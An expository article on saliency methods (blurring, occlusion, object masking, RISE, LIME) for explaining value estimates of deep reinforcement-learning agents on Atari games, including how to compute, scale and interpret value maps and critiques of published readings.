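# Perturbation and occlusion saliency for value estimates in deep reinforcement learning

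## Value functions, critics and saliency maps

Perturbation saliency is a technique for finding which parts of an image affect a neural network's output. A researcher blurs or covers one small region, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this across the image produces a heat map. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. Many such networks also continually predict how much reward is still to come. This prediction is the value estimate, and a heat map of the regions that affect it is a value map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, drew value maps for agents playing Atari 2600 games, and much of the later argument concerns their method.

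The technique belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field and sorts methods by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour, or a single action. A value map does not fit neatly into these categories because it explains a prediction.

### One frame of Enduro

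In the Atari racing game Enduro, a frame might show the player's car low on the road, a rival directly in front of it, open road up to the horizon, and the score. For a reinforcement-learning agent, that frame is the state $s$, the information it has when it must act. (One frame doesn't show how fast the gap is closing, so real agents get a little more. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed their network a short run of recent frames, and Greydanus and colleagues used a network with a memory.) The action $a$ is one of nine joystick commands. The game then returns a new frame and a reward $r$, which is one point when the player overtakes a car and zero on most other steps. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

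Reinforcement learning aims at more than the next point. The quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Greydanus and colleagues set it to 0.99. At that setting a car overtaken ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 of a point, and one overtaken a hundred steps from now for about 0.37. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the factor does with a short row of squares and a reward at one end. With $\gamma = 0$ only the step that enters the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$ every move in every square looks equally good, since the agent can always get there eventually. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the shorter route is worth more.

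Three further quantities build on the return. The value $V(s)$ is the return to expect, on average, from state $s$ if the agent keeps to its current policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and then goes back to its policy. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and it tells how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three actions, that the Enduro frame looks like this:

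| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.6 | 12 | +0.8 |
| Hold course | 0.1 | 7 | −4.2 |
| Steer right | 0.3 | 11 | −0.2 |

The value of the frame is the weighted average of the Q-values: 0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.3 × 11 = 11.2. The advantages always average to zero under the same weights.

Real differences between actions are often far smaller than these. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the best and second-best actions' Q-values, while the average state value was about 15. Most of each Q-value there is therefore $V(s)$, which all actions share.

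### The critic and what it learns

An actor-critic agent learns to estimate $V(s)$, which the screen doesn't show, alongside its policy. The actor chooses actions and the critic outputs the value estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, a widely used version in which the actor and critic are two outputs of one network and share every layer before the last. Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with A3C. Their network passes an 80-by-80 grey image through four convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and a memory layer of 256 units. It then outputs one value estimate and one logit (a raw score that the network turns into a probability) for each action. For Enduro, which has nine actions, it outputs ten numbers.

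Training uses the critic's predictions to adjust the actor. Suppose the agent swerves left and the return that follows is higher than the critic predicted. The difference is an estimate of the advantage of swerving left, and the training rule uses it to make that action more likely in that state. A return below the prediction makes the action less likely. After training, the actor alone picks the actions, so the value estimate can still be read but no longer affects the behaviour of this kind of agent. An agent built on Q-values has no separate actor and normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a change in the predictions can change its behaviour directly.

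Training adjusts the critic to shrink the temporal-difference error, which is a target minus a prediction. The target is the reward just received plus $\gamma V(s')$ for the new frame $s'$, and the prediction is $V(s)$ for the old frame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that in deep networks this error, the standard critic loss, can differ numerically from the change in prediction that an update produces.

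A value map therefore explains a learned prediction, which may be wrong. One reason is that the critic's training target includes its own estimate for the next frame, so an error in that estimate can spread to earlier frames. Murphy notes that this procedure converges on the correct values under suitable conditions when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, but that it may diverge with nonlinear functions such as neural networks. Q-learning, the usual way to train Q-values, can also overestimate them because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it uses the same estimates to select the best next action and to evaluate it.

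If a critic overestimates the value of every frame with a white car in it, a saliency method that works perfectly will highlight the white car. $V(s)$ also depends on the current policy, so even a correct critic may predict a crash from a frame that a better driver would find easy.

### Gradients and perturbations

A saliency map is an image laid over the input, brighter where the input has more influence on an output the researcher chooses. The same frame and network can give a value map, computed from the critic's output, and a policy map, computed from the actor's. Greydanus and colleagues generally print value maps in red and policy maps in blue. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a critique of how researchers use saliency maps, uses the same colours.

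Gradient methods came first. For each pixel $x_i$, they compute the derivative $\partial V / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the value estimate changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Together, these derivatives form the Jacobian, so the method is called Jacobian saliency. It takes little compute, and its mathematical meaning is exact.

A Jacobian map describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change. Perturbation methods make a finite, visible change, such as blurring the rival car into a smudge, and compare the output before and after. The two methods can give opposite results. For example, a critic's value estimate might fall as the rival's pixels stand out more from the road, until extra contrast makes no difference. In a frame where the rival is well past that point, the derivative is zero and the Jacobian map leaves the car dark. Blurring the car away makes the estimate jump,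 so the perturbation map highlights it. The Jacobian map is correct about tiny changes but gives little information about what would happen if the car were absent.

Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps of Atari agents generally poor and hard to interpret, and they attributed this to the kind of change that a gradient describes. The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest. Moving an image in that direction tends to make it unrealistic, because almost none of the possible ways to fill an 80-by-80 grid with shades of grey look like a frame from a game. The resulting map therefore describes how the output responds to images the agent is unlikely to see.

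A local blur, by contrast, has a physical interpretation. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position uncertain. Atrey and colleagues object, however, that the game could not have drawn the blurred frame either. Greydanus and colleagues also note that the change in output after a blur approximates the gradient along one direction, from the sharp image to the blurred one. They hypothesized that this restriction makes their maps easier to read than gradient maps, but side-by-side pictures of the two are at best suggestive evidence for this.

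### Two maps of the same frame

A value map and a policy map can differ even when they come from the same network at the same instant. The definitions of value and advantage allow this. Suppose a clear road ahead adds two points to the Q-value of every action. $V(s)$ then rises by two, but the advantages stay the same. If a car on the left instead lowers the Q-value of steering left and raises that of steering right, by amounts that cancel in the average, the advantages change without affecting $V(s)$.

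Wang and colleagues reported a case from Enduro that comes close to the first of these. Their agent was a Q-network with no actor. After some shared layers it splits into two streams, one that outputs a single number $V(s)$ and one that outputs an advantage for each action, and a final step combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \text{mean of } A(s,\cdot)\Big)$$

Subtracting the mean advantage fixes the split between $V$ and $A$. With the sum $V + A$ alone, adding ten to the value stream and taking ten from every advantage would leave the Q-values unchanged. Averaging both sides over the actions shows that the subtraction also makes the value stream output the unweighted mean of the Q-values. Bad actions count as much as good ones in this mean, so the output is closely related to a critic's value estimate but not identical to it.

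Wang and colleagues then drew Jacobian maps for each stream at two moments of play. With no cars in front, the value map was bright on the score and on the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. A car at the horizon affects future reward long before it affects the next move. The advantage map was nearly blank at that moment, but it lit up on the car when one was immediately ahead. Wang and colleagues explain that steering hardly matters on an empty road but becomes urgent when a car is just ahead.

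Two frames from one trained network are weak evidence, and the maps are gradient maps, which have the weakness that Greydanus and colleagues criticized. But Greydanus and colleagues found the same pattern in actor-critic agents when they measured how blurring parts of the input changed the value estimate and the logits. The regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic. This can happen even when the actor and critic share a network, because each output has its own weights on the last shared layer. The critic can therefore rely on features that the actor nearly ignores, and vice versa.

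An actor and critic with separate networks also learn different internal features. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To act well, it only needs to know whether the part in front of it is defective, but to predict the total reward, it also needs to know how many parts are still to come. They tested the idea on agents trained in Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, by measuring how much information each network's features carried. Compared with a shared network's features, a separate critic's carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and a separate actor's carried 20% less. The actor's features carried 23% more information about the action just taken, and the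 critic's carried 48% less.

However, information about state values rose in both the actor (by 37%) and the critic (by 41%) in that experiment, so the actor's features held plenty of value information too. These measurements concern features inside the network, not saliency maps, but they give a reason to expect value maps and policy maps to differ in current agents as well as in those of 2015.

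The score is the oddest region highlighted in the Enduro value map, because its digits don't affect how the cars move. Wang and colleagues reported the highlight without explaining it. The critic may use the score to estimate how far the race has gone, and so how much reward is left to collect. It may instead have learned an accidental link between certain digits and good results in training. Or its output may be sensitive to small changes in those pixels for reasons unrelated to what the score means. Atrey and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that researchers usually take a bright region to mark what the agent is focusing on. That interpretation doesn't distinguish between the three possibilities.

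## How blurring, occlusion and object masking produce a value map

Methods for drawing a value map differ in how they change the frame and in how they convert the resulting change in the value estimate into brightness. The conversion matters because the best-known score can make a pellet and an enemy equally bright even when one raises the value estimate and the other lowers it.

### Blurring around a point

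Greydanus and colleagues start from the current frame $I_t$, an 80-by-80 grid of grey levels between 0 and 1. They blur a copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The filter's width, $\sigma_A$, is 3 pixels. Then they pick a point $(i,j)$ and build a mask $M(i,j)$, a grid of weights that peaks at that point and falls away as a Gaussian with variance 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). The mask sets how much of the blurred copy $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ goes into the perturbed frame:

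$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the mask peaks at 1, its weight is about 0.61 five pixels from the centre, 0.14 at ten pixels and 0.01 at fifteen. If a pixel five pixels from the centre has a brightness of 0.9 in the original frame and 0.3 in the fully blurred one, its brightness in the perturbed frame is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.3, or about 0.53.

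The network then runs on the perturbed frame, and the score for the point is half the squared change in the value estimate:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the perturbed frame in last place.

Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues instead score every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs, plus one for the original frame. They enlarge the resulting 16-by-16 grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the frame. Neighbouring blurs overlap heavily at this spacing, so small objects aren't missed. The overlap also lowers the map's resolution. A ball two pixels wide appears as a broad smear because blurs centred several pixels away also blur it.

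Each run also produces new logits, so a policy map needs no extra runs. Its score is half the sum of the squared differences between the old and new logits. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than action probabilities. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same blur but measures the change in an internal layer's activations, so its maps show what affects the network's features rather than its value estimate.

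Blurring removes only detail. In the middle of a large area of uniform colour, averaging identical pixels changes nothing, so the score there is close to zero even if the critic relies heavily on that colour.

### What the agent still remembers

The blur changes only the current frame and leaves the network's memory of earlier frames intact. The code in xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a worked example that reproduces the Breakout maps, stores the memory from the previous step and feeds it to the network with every perturbed frame. When a blur hides the ball, the memory may therefore still contain the ball's earlier position and motion. A dim ball on the map could mean either that the critic does not use information about the ball or that it can infer the ball's position without this frame.

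The same problem arises in agents that take a stack of recent frames instead. If a researcher hides an enemy only in the newest of four frames, the other three still show it.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested memory directly by shrinking the memory vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. A memory vector has no spatial layout, so this test gives one number per time step rather than a map. In Pong and Breakout, the number peaked just before the ball hit the paddle. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear.

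The Pong and Breakout result is consistent with the agent using memory to time its shot, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. They measured the actor's output, so the test doesn't show how much the critic depends on memory.

### Covering a patch

Occlusion saliency is simpler and older. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photo or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photo and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photo of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square left the ball visible while covering the face, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

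Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, so the important regions are the ones where their map is low. To get a value map in which a larger number means more influence, subtract the new estimate from the old one. For a pixel $\lambda$ and a frame $s'_\lambda$ with a patch over that pixel,

$$S_{\text{occ}}(\lambda) = V(s) - V(s'_\lambda)$$

Occlusion needs a patch size, a step length and a fill colour, and the colour can change the map a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues chose to blur partly because a grey square adds its own edges and colour. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch in those games nearly deletes what it covers.

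Huber and colleagues worked with Q-networks, so they measured the Q-value of the action the agent chose in the original frame. They kept measuring that action even when the patch gave another action a higher Q-value. Otherwise, the score would mix changes in the original action's Q-value with switches to a different action.

### Painting out an object

A square patch may cover half an enemy and some of the wall beside it. Object saliency hides whole objects instead. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) first find the objects by template matching. A template is a small picture of one kind of object, such as a ghost. The software slides it across the frame and computes how well it matches at each position. In a companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) made the templates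 by hand for each game. Their matching rule subtracts the average brightness from the template and from the patch of screen under it, multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and normalises the sum, so a uniformly darker or brighter ghost still matches.

Each detected object $o$ is then painted over with the background colour to make a new frame $s_o$, and the score is the signed change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

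$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if $w_o$ is positive and "bad" if it is negative, because removing a bad object raises the Q-value. Their published example comes from a Q-network playing Ms. Pac-Man. Replacing $Q$ with $V$ gives a value map. This would work on the actor-critic version of the agent that Li and colleagues also built, which has a separate value output.

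Some of their agents receive the picture plus an additional input channel for each type of object, with a 1 wherever the object appears and a 0 elsewhere. To hide a ghost from such an agent, the researcher has to paint it out of the picture and also clear it from the ghost channel, which would otherwise still give its position.

Object saliency takes little compute. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough because the original frame's Q-value is the same in every comparison. The method's main weakness is that it can score only objects that someone has made a template for. For example, the score display that lit up in Wang and colleagues' Enduro map would appear on an object map only if a researcher had thought to include it.

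### Signed and squared scores

Suppose the critic gives a frame of Ms. Pac-Man a value of 2.0. Hiding a pellet lowers the estimate to 1.4, and hiding an enemy raises it to 2.6.

| Hidden region | New estimate | Signed score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | 1.4 | +0.6 | 0.18 |
| Enemy | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| Empty corridor | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared score is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 for both objects, so they would look equally bright in a blur saliency map. The signed score distinguishes the object that raises the critic's value estimate from the one that lowers it.

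Squaring makes sense for a policy map, where it combines the changes in several logits into one number. A value estimate is already one number, so a researcher could keep the sign of the change and make a signed blur map from the same 257 runs.

Squaring also exaggerates contrast. If hiding a third object moved the estimate by 0.06, its signed score would be a tenth of the pellet's, but its squared score would be a hundredth. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, with the pellet at 255, that object would be at about 3 and practically invisible. A dark region on a squared map may therefore still have a modest effect on the value estimate.

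### Hiding many regions at once

Blur, occlusion and object saliency all hide one region at a time, so they can miss objects that duplicate each other's effect. For example, two enemies might stand in a corridor that either could block alone. If the value estimate is 2.0 with both present, 2.0 with either one removed and 3.0 with both removed, every one-at-a-time score is zero, even though the enemies together lower the estimate by 1.0. RISE and LIME, which were developed mainly for classifiers, avoid this problem by hiding regions in random combinations.

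Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. They estimate it from $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$:

$$S_{\text{RISE}}(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $f$ is any single-number output of the network, such as $V$, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask weight. Masking every pixel independently would allow a huge number of possible masks, and the resulting speckle could disturb the output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start with a small random grid, 7 by 7 in their experiments, and turn each cell on or off with equal probability. They then enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random amount. The smoothing makes some mask weights fractional. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes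 that the score is therefore exactly the average output with the pixel visible only if the smoothing is ignored.

A RISE score is an average of the output rather than a change in it. If hiding both the pellet and the enemy in the earlier example brings the estimate back to 2.0, and the masks hide each of them half the time, the pellet scores 2.3, the average of 2.0 and 2.6. The enemy scores 1.7, the average of 2.0 and 1.4. The empty corridor scores the overall average of 2.0, so the neutral level on this map is 2.0 rather than zero. In the two-enemy example, each enemy scores 2.0 and the corridor scores 2.25, so RISE detects an influence that the other methods missed.

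The offset also adds noise. With a limited number of masks, some pixels happen to be visible more often than others, and the formula multiplies this imbalance by the size of the output. For on-off masks with visibility probability $p$, the resulting error has a standard deviation of about $V\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$. Huber and colleagues chose 1,000 masks with $p = 0.5$, which makes the error about 3% of the value. For Wang and colleagues' average state value of 15 in Seaquest, the error would be nearly 0.5, easily enough to hide a small object's effect. Subtracting the average output from each $f(I \odot M_i)$ before applying the formula removes most of this noise. The problem is less severe for classifiers, for which Petsiuk and colleagues designed the method, because probabilities never exceed 1.

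LIME uses random combinations to fit a simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and record the network's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros marks which superpixels are still visible. LIME then looks for a linear model,

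$$g(z') = b + \sum_k w_k z'_k,$$

that keeps the weighted error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \kappa(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \kappa(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The weight $\kappa(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original image $x$. $D$ measures the distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues omit the constant $b$ from the model, but a value estimate needs it because the estimate may not be zero when everything is hidden. To keep the explanation readable, LIME first selects a limited number of superpixels and fits weights only for those. The weight $w_k$ is the signed score for superpixel $k$.

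In the pellet-and-enemy example, LIME recovers +0.6 and −0.6 exactly because the two effects are additive. With the two enemies in the corridor, a fit that weights all four combinations equally gives each enemy −0.5. That is a reasonable summary, but the linear model predicts 1.75 for the original frame when the true estimate is 2.0. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear model where the network is highly nonlinear, and they suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. They also note that superpixels can't express some explanations, such as why a model calls sepia-toned photos "retro", because no single patch is responsible.

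Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as a method for models that predict a class (classifiers) or a number (regressors), so it also covers critics. None of the five methods needs the network's weights or gradients, and a researcher can apply any of them to the value estimate, one action's Q-value or a single logit. Saulières describes a 2023 variant by Yan and colleagues that measures the change in the advantage. SARFA, a score designed to isolate influence on one action, can use either a blur or a patch.

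### Units and normalisation

A value estimate is in units of reward, and those units are arbitrary. If we multiply every reward in the example by 10, an equally accurate critic outputs 20, 14 and 26 instead of 2.0, 1.4 and 2.6. The signed scores grow tenfold, to +6 and −6, and the squared scores grow a hundredfold, from 0.18 to 18, although the game and the best way to play it are the same.

Published agents scale rewards differently. According to Iyer and colleagues, earlier work on Atari cut every reward above 1 down to 1. Iyer and colleagues instead divided rewards by the largest one in the game, because cutting them off makes it hard to tell apart objects that give different rewards. Huber and colleagues scaled theirs so that the smallest possible reward was 1. A raw score of 0.18 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

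Even within one agent, the scale of the Q-values shifts from frame to frame. Huber and colleagues saw Q-values of around 1 in some Pac-Man states and around 50 in others. If one object accounts for a tenth of the Q-value in each state, hiding it changes the Q-value by 0.1 in the first and by 5 in the second. The saliency scores, computed as half the squared change, are then 0.005 and 12.5. On a shared brightness scale, the first object would be invisible.

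The usual remedy is to normalise each frame's map separately. For example, xaitk-saliency's *SquaredDifferenceScoring* scales every map to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 then has no effect on the map, but the map no longer shows how much the estimate changed. Hiding a pellet might change the estimate by 0.6 in one frame, while hiding any region of the next frame changes it by at most 0.006. The squared score is then ten thousand times smaller in the second frame, but both maps have a spot at full brightness. In a video, a region can also light up only because a more influential one has left the screen. Using one scale for a whole episode avoids both problems, but the map is dark in frames where no region has much effect on the estimate.

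Rescaling a signed map to run from 0 to 1 can make the background the brightest part of the picture. If the only influential object in a frame is an enemy with a score of −0.6, rescaling moves the enemy to 0 and the empty corridor, which scored 0, to 1. A colour scale centred on zero, with one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, prevents this.

Comparing the brightness of a value map with that of a policy map is also unreliable. In their paper's notebook, Greydanus and colleagues multiply the actor's scores by 200 and the critic's by 100 before drawing them, and they call the multiplier a "fudge factor". Logits and rewards have no common unit, so there is no correct ratio between the multipliers. An overlay may look more blue than red only because of the multipliers chosen.

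### Computing cost and software

Most of the cost comes from running the network many times. The xaitk-saliency example makes a video of 601 Breakout frames, which at 257 runs per frame is about 154,000 runs. Huber and colleagues timed single maps of their Q-networks on one graphics card:

| Method | Setting | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1-pixel patch | 10.9 |
| Occlusion | 2-pixel patch | 2.8 |
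| Blur | radius 1 | 22.8 |
| Blur | radius 2 | 5.8 |
| Blur | radius 10 | 0.3 |
| RISE | 1,000 masks | 1.5 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | about 5 |
| LIME | slowest setting tested | 33.6 |

Doubling the patch size or radius cuts the time to about a quarter, because the perturbations are further apart in both directions. LIME's time depends heavily on how finely the segmentation algorithm divides the frame. With an algorithm that makes large segments, LIME's slowest map took 3.9 seconds. Larger images and networks take much longer. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks per photo, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier in 2016.

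The original code for blur saliency is still available from Greydanus (2017), together with trained agents, but it was written for a very early version of the PyTorch library. The Python toolkit xaitk-saliency offers a more recent implementation, which separates perturbing the image from computing the score. Its *Implementations* page lists sliding squares, sliding blurred circles and RISE masks for perturbing the image. The toolkit's occlusion score rounds mask weights to 0 or 1, so a researcher who pairs it with Gaussian masks to get a signed blur map loses the masks' soft edges.

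Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, includes occlusion with signed scores, and its *Lime* fits a linear model as described above. The occlusion function accepts a network that returns a single number, so it works on a critic without changes. It averages the scores where patches overlap and can process several perturbed frames in one batch. A recurrent agent's memory can go in as an additional argument, which the function leaves unperturbed. By default, Captum replaces the hidden pixels with zeros, which means black for frames with grey levels between 0 and 1.

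## What researchers have read from value maps

The best-known readings of value maps come from three Atari agents. Greydanus and colleagues used A3C to train one agent each for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each agent trained for 40 million frames and ended up well above human baselines. The researchers then made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each, watched them and noted what stood out. This is a small sample, and 2,000 frames may not even cover a whole game, since a single game of Breakout ran for 2,771 steps in the notebook the researchers released.

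### The critic in Space Invaders and Breakout

The Space Invaders agent seemed to aim, but Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from play alone whether it picked out single aliens or sprayed shots at dense clusters. In the videos, the actor's map highlighted one alien first, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien later, around the time the agent shot at it. They concluded that the agent picks individual targets, and they interpreted the critic's response as anticipation of the coming reward.

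The timing is consistent with the critic's output reflecting the coming reward, but also with other explanations. The agent's own shot is close to the alien just before a hit, so a single blur obscures both. The critic's map was also bright on an alien that the agent had recently destroyed, which could no longer earn it points. If the critic's output does reflect the coming reward, hiding the target should lower the value estimate, but the saliency score squares the change and so doesn't show whether the estimate rose or fell.

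In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, and the ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, scoring quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was fairly dark in one frame and bright on the far-left bricks 20 frames later. The bricks stayed bright for about 70 frames. The researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game, but they concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

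The word "mode" may be too strong. Squaring exaggerates contrast, so a gradual change can look like a switch. Also, the bright region was on the critic's map, and the actor, not the critic, chooses the actions. The map is evidence that the predicted reward had become sensitive to those bricks, but it doesn't show whether the agent was aiming at them. Atrey and colleagues later tested that by moving the tunnel.

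Without any interpretation, a map shows that blurring one region of a particular frame changed the network's value estimate more than blurring other regions did. A video shows this for a series of frames. Neither shows which property of the region matters, whether the pattern would hold in another game, or whether the agent would play differently if the region changed.

### Actor readings

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the agent lined up the shot, its saliency map was bright on its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. After the shot, the brightness moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent exploits the game's determinism by making a precise series of moves, and that it has overfitted to this opponent. They describe the map as the agent's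 attention and don't separate actor from critic, but their conclusion is about how the agent acts.

A ball that stays dark on the saliency map is weak evidence of overfitting, because the network's memory may already hold the ball's position and speed. If the agent has overfit to its opponent, it should do much worse against one that moves differently, but Greydanus and colleagues didn't report such a test.

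Greydanus and colleagues also drew maps for agents that played badly, but for these they showed only the actor's maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents were bright on corridors but dark on the ghosts and on Pac-Man. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. This is a good use of a map, since it led to something they could verify by other means. The critic's maps would have been useful too. An agent that is caught still loses the pellets it would have eaten later, so an accurate critic should respond to a nearby ghost. If the critic did respond, the fault would lie more with the actor.

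### How the maps change during training

Greydanus and colleagues saved each agent every ten million frames during training and drew maps for each saved version on the same set of frames. In Breakout, the critic's map was diffuse at first and later became bright in the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes, while the actor's map settled on the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, the maps were diffuse early on and later highlighted individual aliens, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen.

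The frames came from games played by the fully trained agents. The comparison is fair in that every version gets the same frames. But an agent early in training rarely reaches a position with a half-dug tunnel, so the early maps partly show how a network responds to unfamiliar images.

The descriptions also vary between publications. In the 2017 workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the early Space Invaders maps focused on the spaceship and occasionally on a cluster of enemies. In the 2018 version, they wrote that half-trained agents focused on the shield in front of the ship. For Pong, the 2018 version reports a slight shift towards the ball, while Greydanus emphasizes in a blog post that the agent starts to ignore the opponent during the kill shot. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much the description of a map depends on what the viewer picks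 out. A ship and the shield above it are also hard to tell apart in a map made with wide, overlapping blurs.

### Hint pixels

Nobody knew what these agents relied on, so there was nothing to check the maps against. Greydanus and colleagues therefore trained more agents for which they had good reason to expect a particular answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the action that a strong, trained expert agent rated most probable. One group, which they called overfit, learned to predict the expert's actions with these hints available. A control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the ball, the paddle and other features of the game.

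Greydanus and colleagues stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents' maps bright on the hint pixels. The researchers also showed the videos to students to find out whether non-experts could spot the difference.

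This is stronger evidence than a reading of an ordinary map because the researchers knew what a correct map should look like before they drew it. If the hint pixels had stayed dark for the overfit agents, the method would have failed the test. The control group's frames also contained hint pixels, so the difference between the groups can't come from the pixels being conspicuous.

The test is still easy, because the cue sat apart from everything else on the screen and revealed the answer. A method could pass it and still miss a subtler dependence. Greydanus and colleagues themselves called the example contrived in the workshop version. They also didn't report scrambling the hints for a trained overfit agent. A sharp drop in its score would have directly confirmed that it relied on them.

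The test has a more basic problem for value maps because these agents may not have had a meaningful critic. They learned to imitate an expert's actions, and neither version of the paper mentions a target for the value estimate. Greydanus (2017) released the overfit agents in *visualize atari* but did not say whether or how their value output was trained.

If training had adjusted only the action outputs, the final weights that produce the value estimate would have kept their random starting values, and the estimate would predict nothing. Its map could still look convincing by highlighting the hint pixels, because the actor and critic share every earlier layer and those layers would carry information about the hints.

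The experiment supports policy maps directly but value maps only by analogy. A comparable test for a critic would add a cue that predicts reward without affecting the best action, such as a pixel that shows whether the next brick is worth double. If both maps are good, only the value map should highlight that pixel.

### A survey of 46 claims

Few researchers have followed up their readings with an experiment of any kind. Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims:

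| Type of map | Claims | Propose an explanation | Backed by a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 (87%) | 3 (7%) |

(Attention maps come from a component built into some networks that weights parts of the image.)

One of the three follow-ups tested whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, as its maps suggested. The researchers placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had taken in training, and the agent carried on without eating it. In another, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, so they ran more games and found that it mostly suffocated rather than dying in collisions.

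Some claims are hard to test. Atrey and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, a game in which the player rescues divers and shoots enemies. The claim is that a diver showed up in the saliency map but was "misunderstood as an enemy" and shot at. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could falsify a claim about misunderstanding. A narrower claim, that the network treats divers as enemies, could be tested by replacing a diver with an enemy. If the claim is true, the network's Q-values should stay nearly the same.

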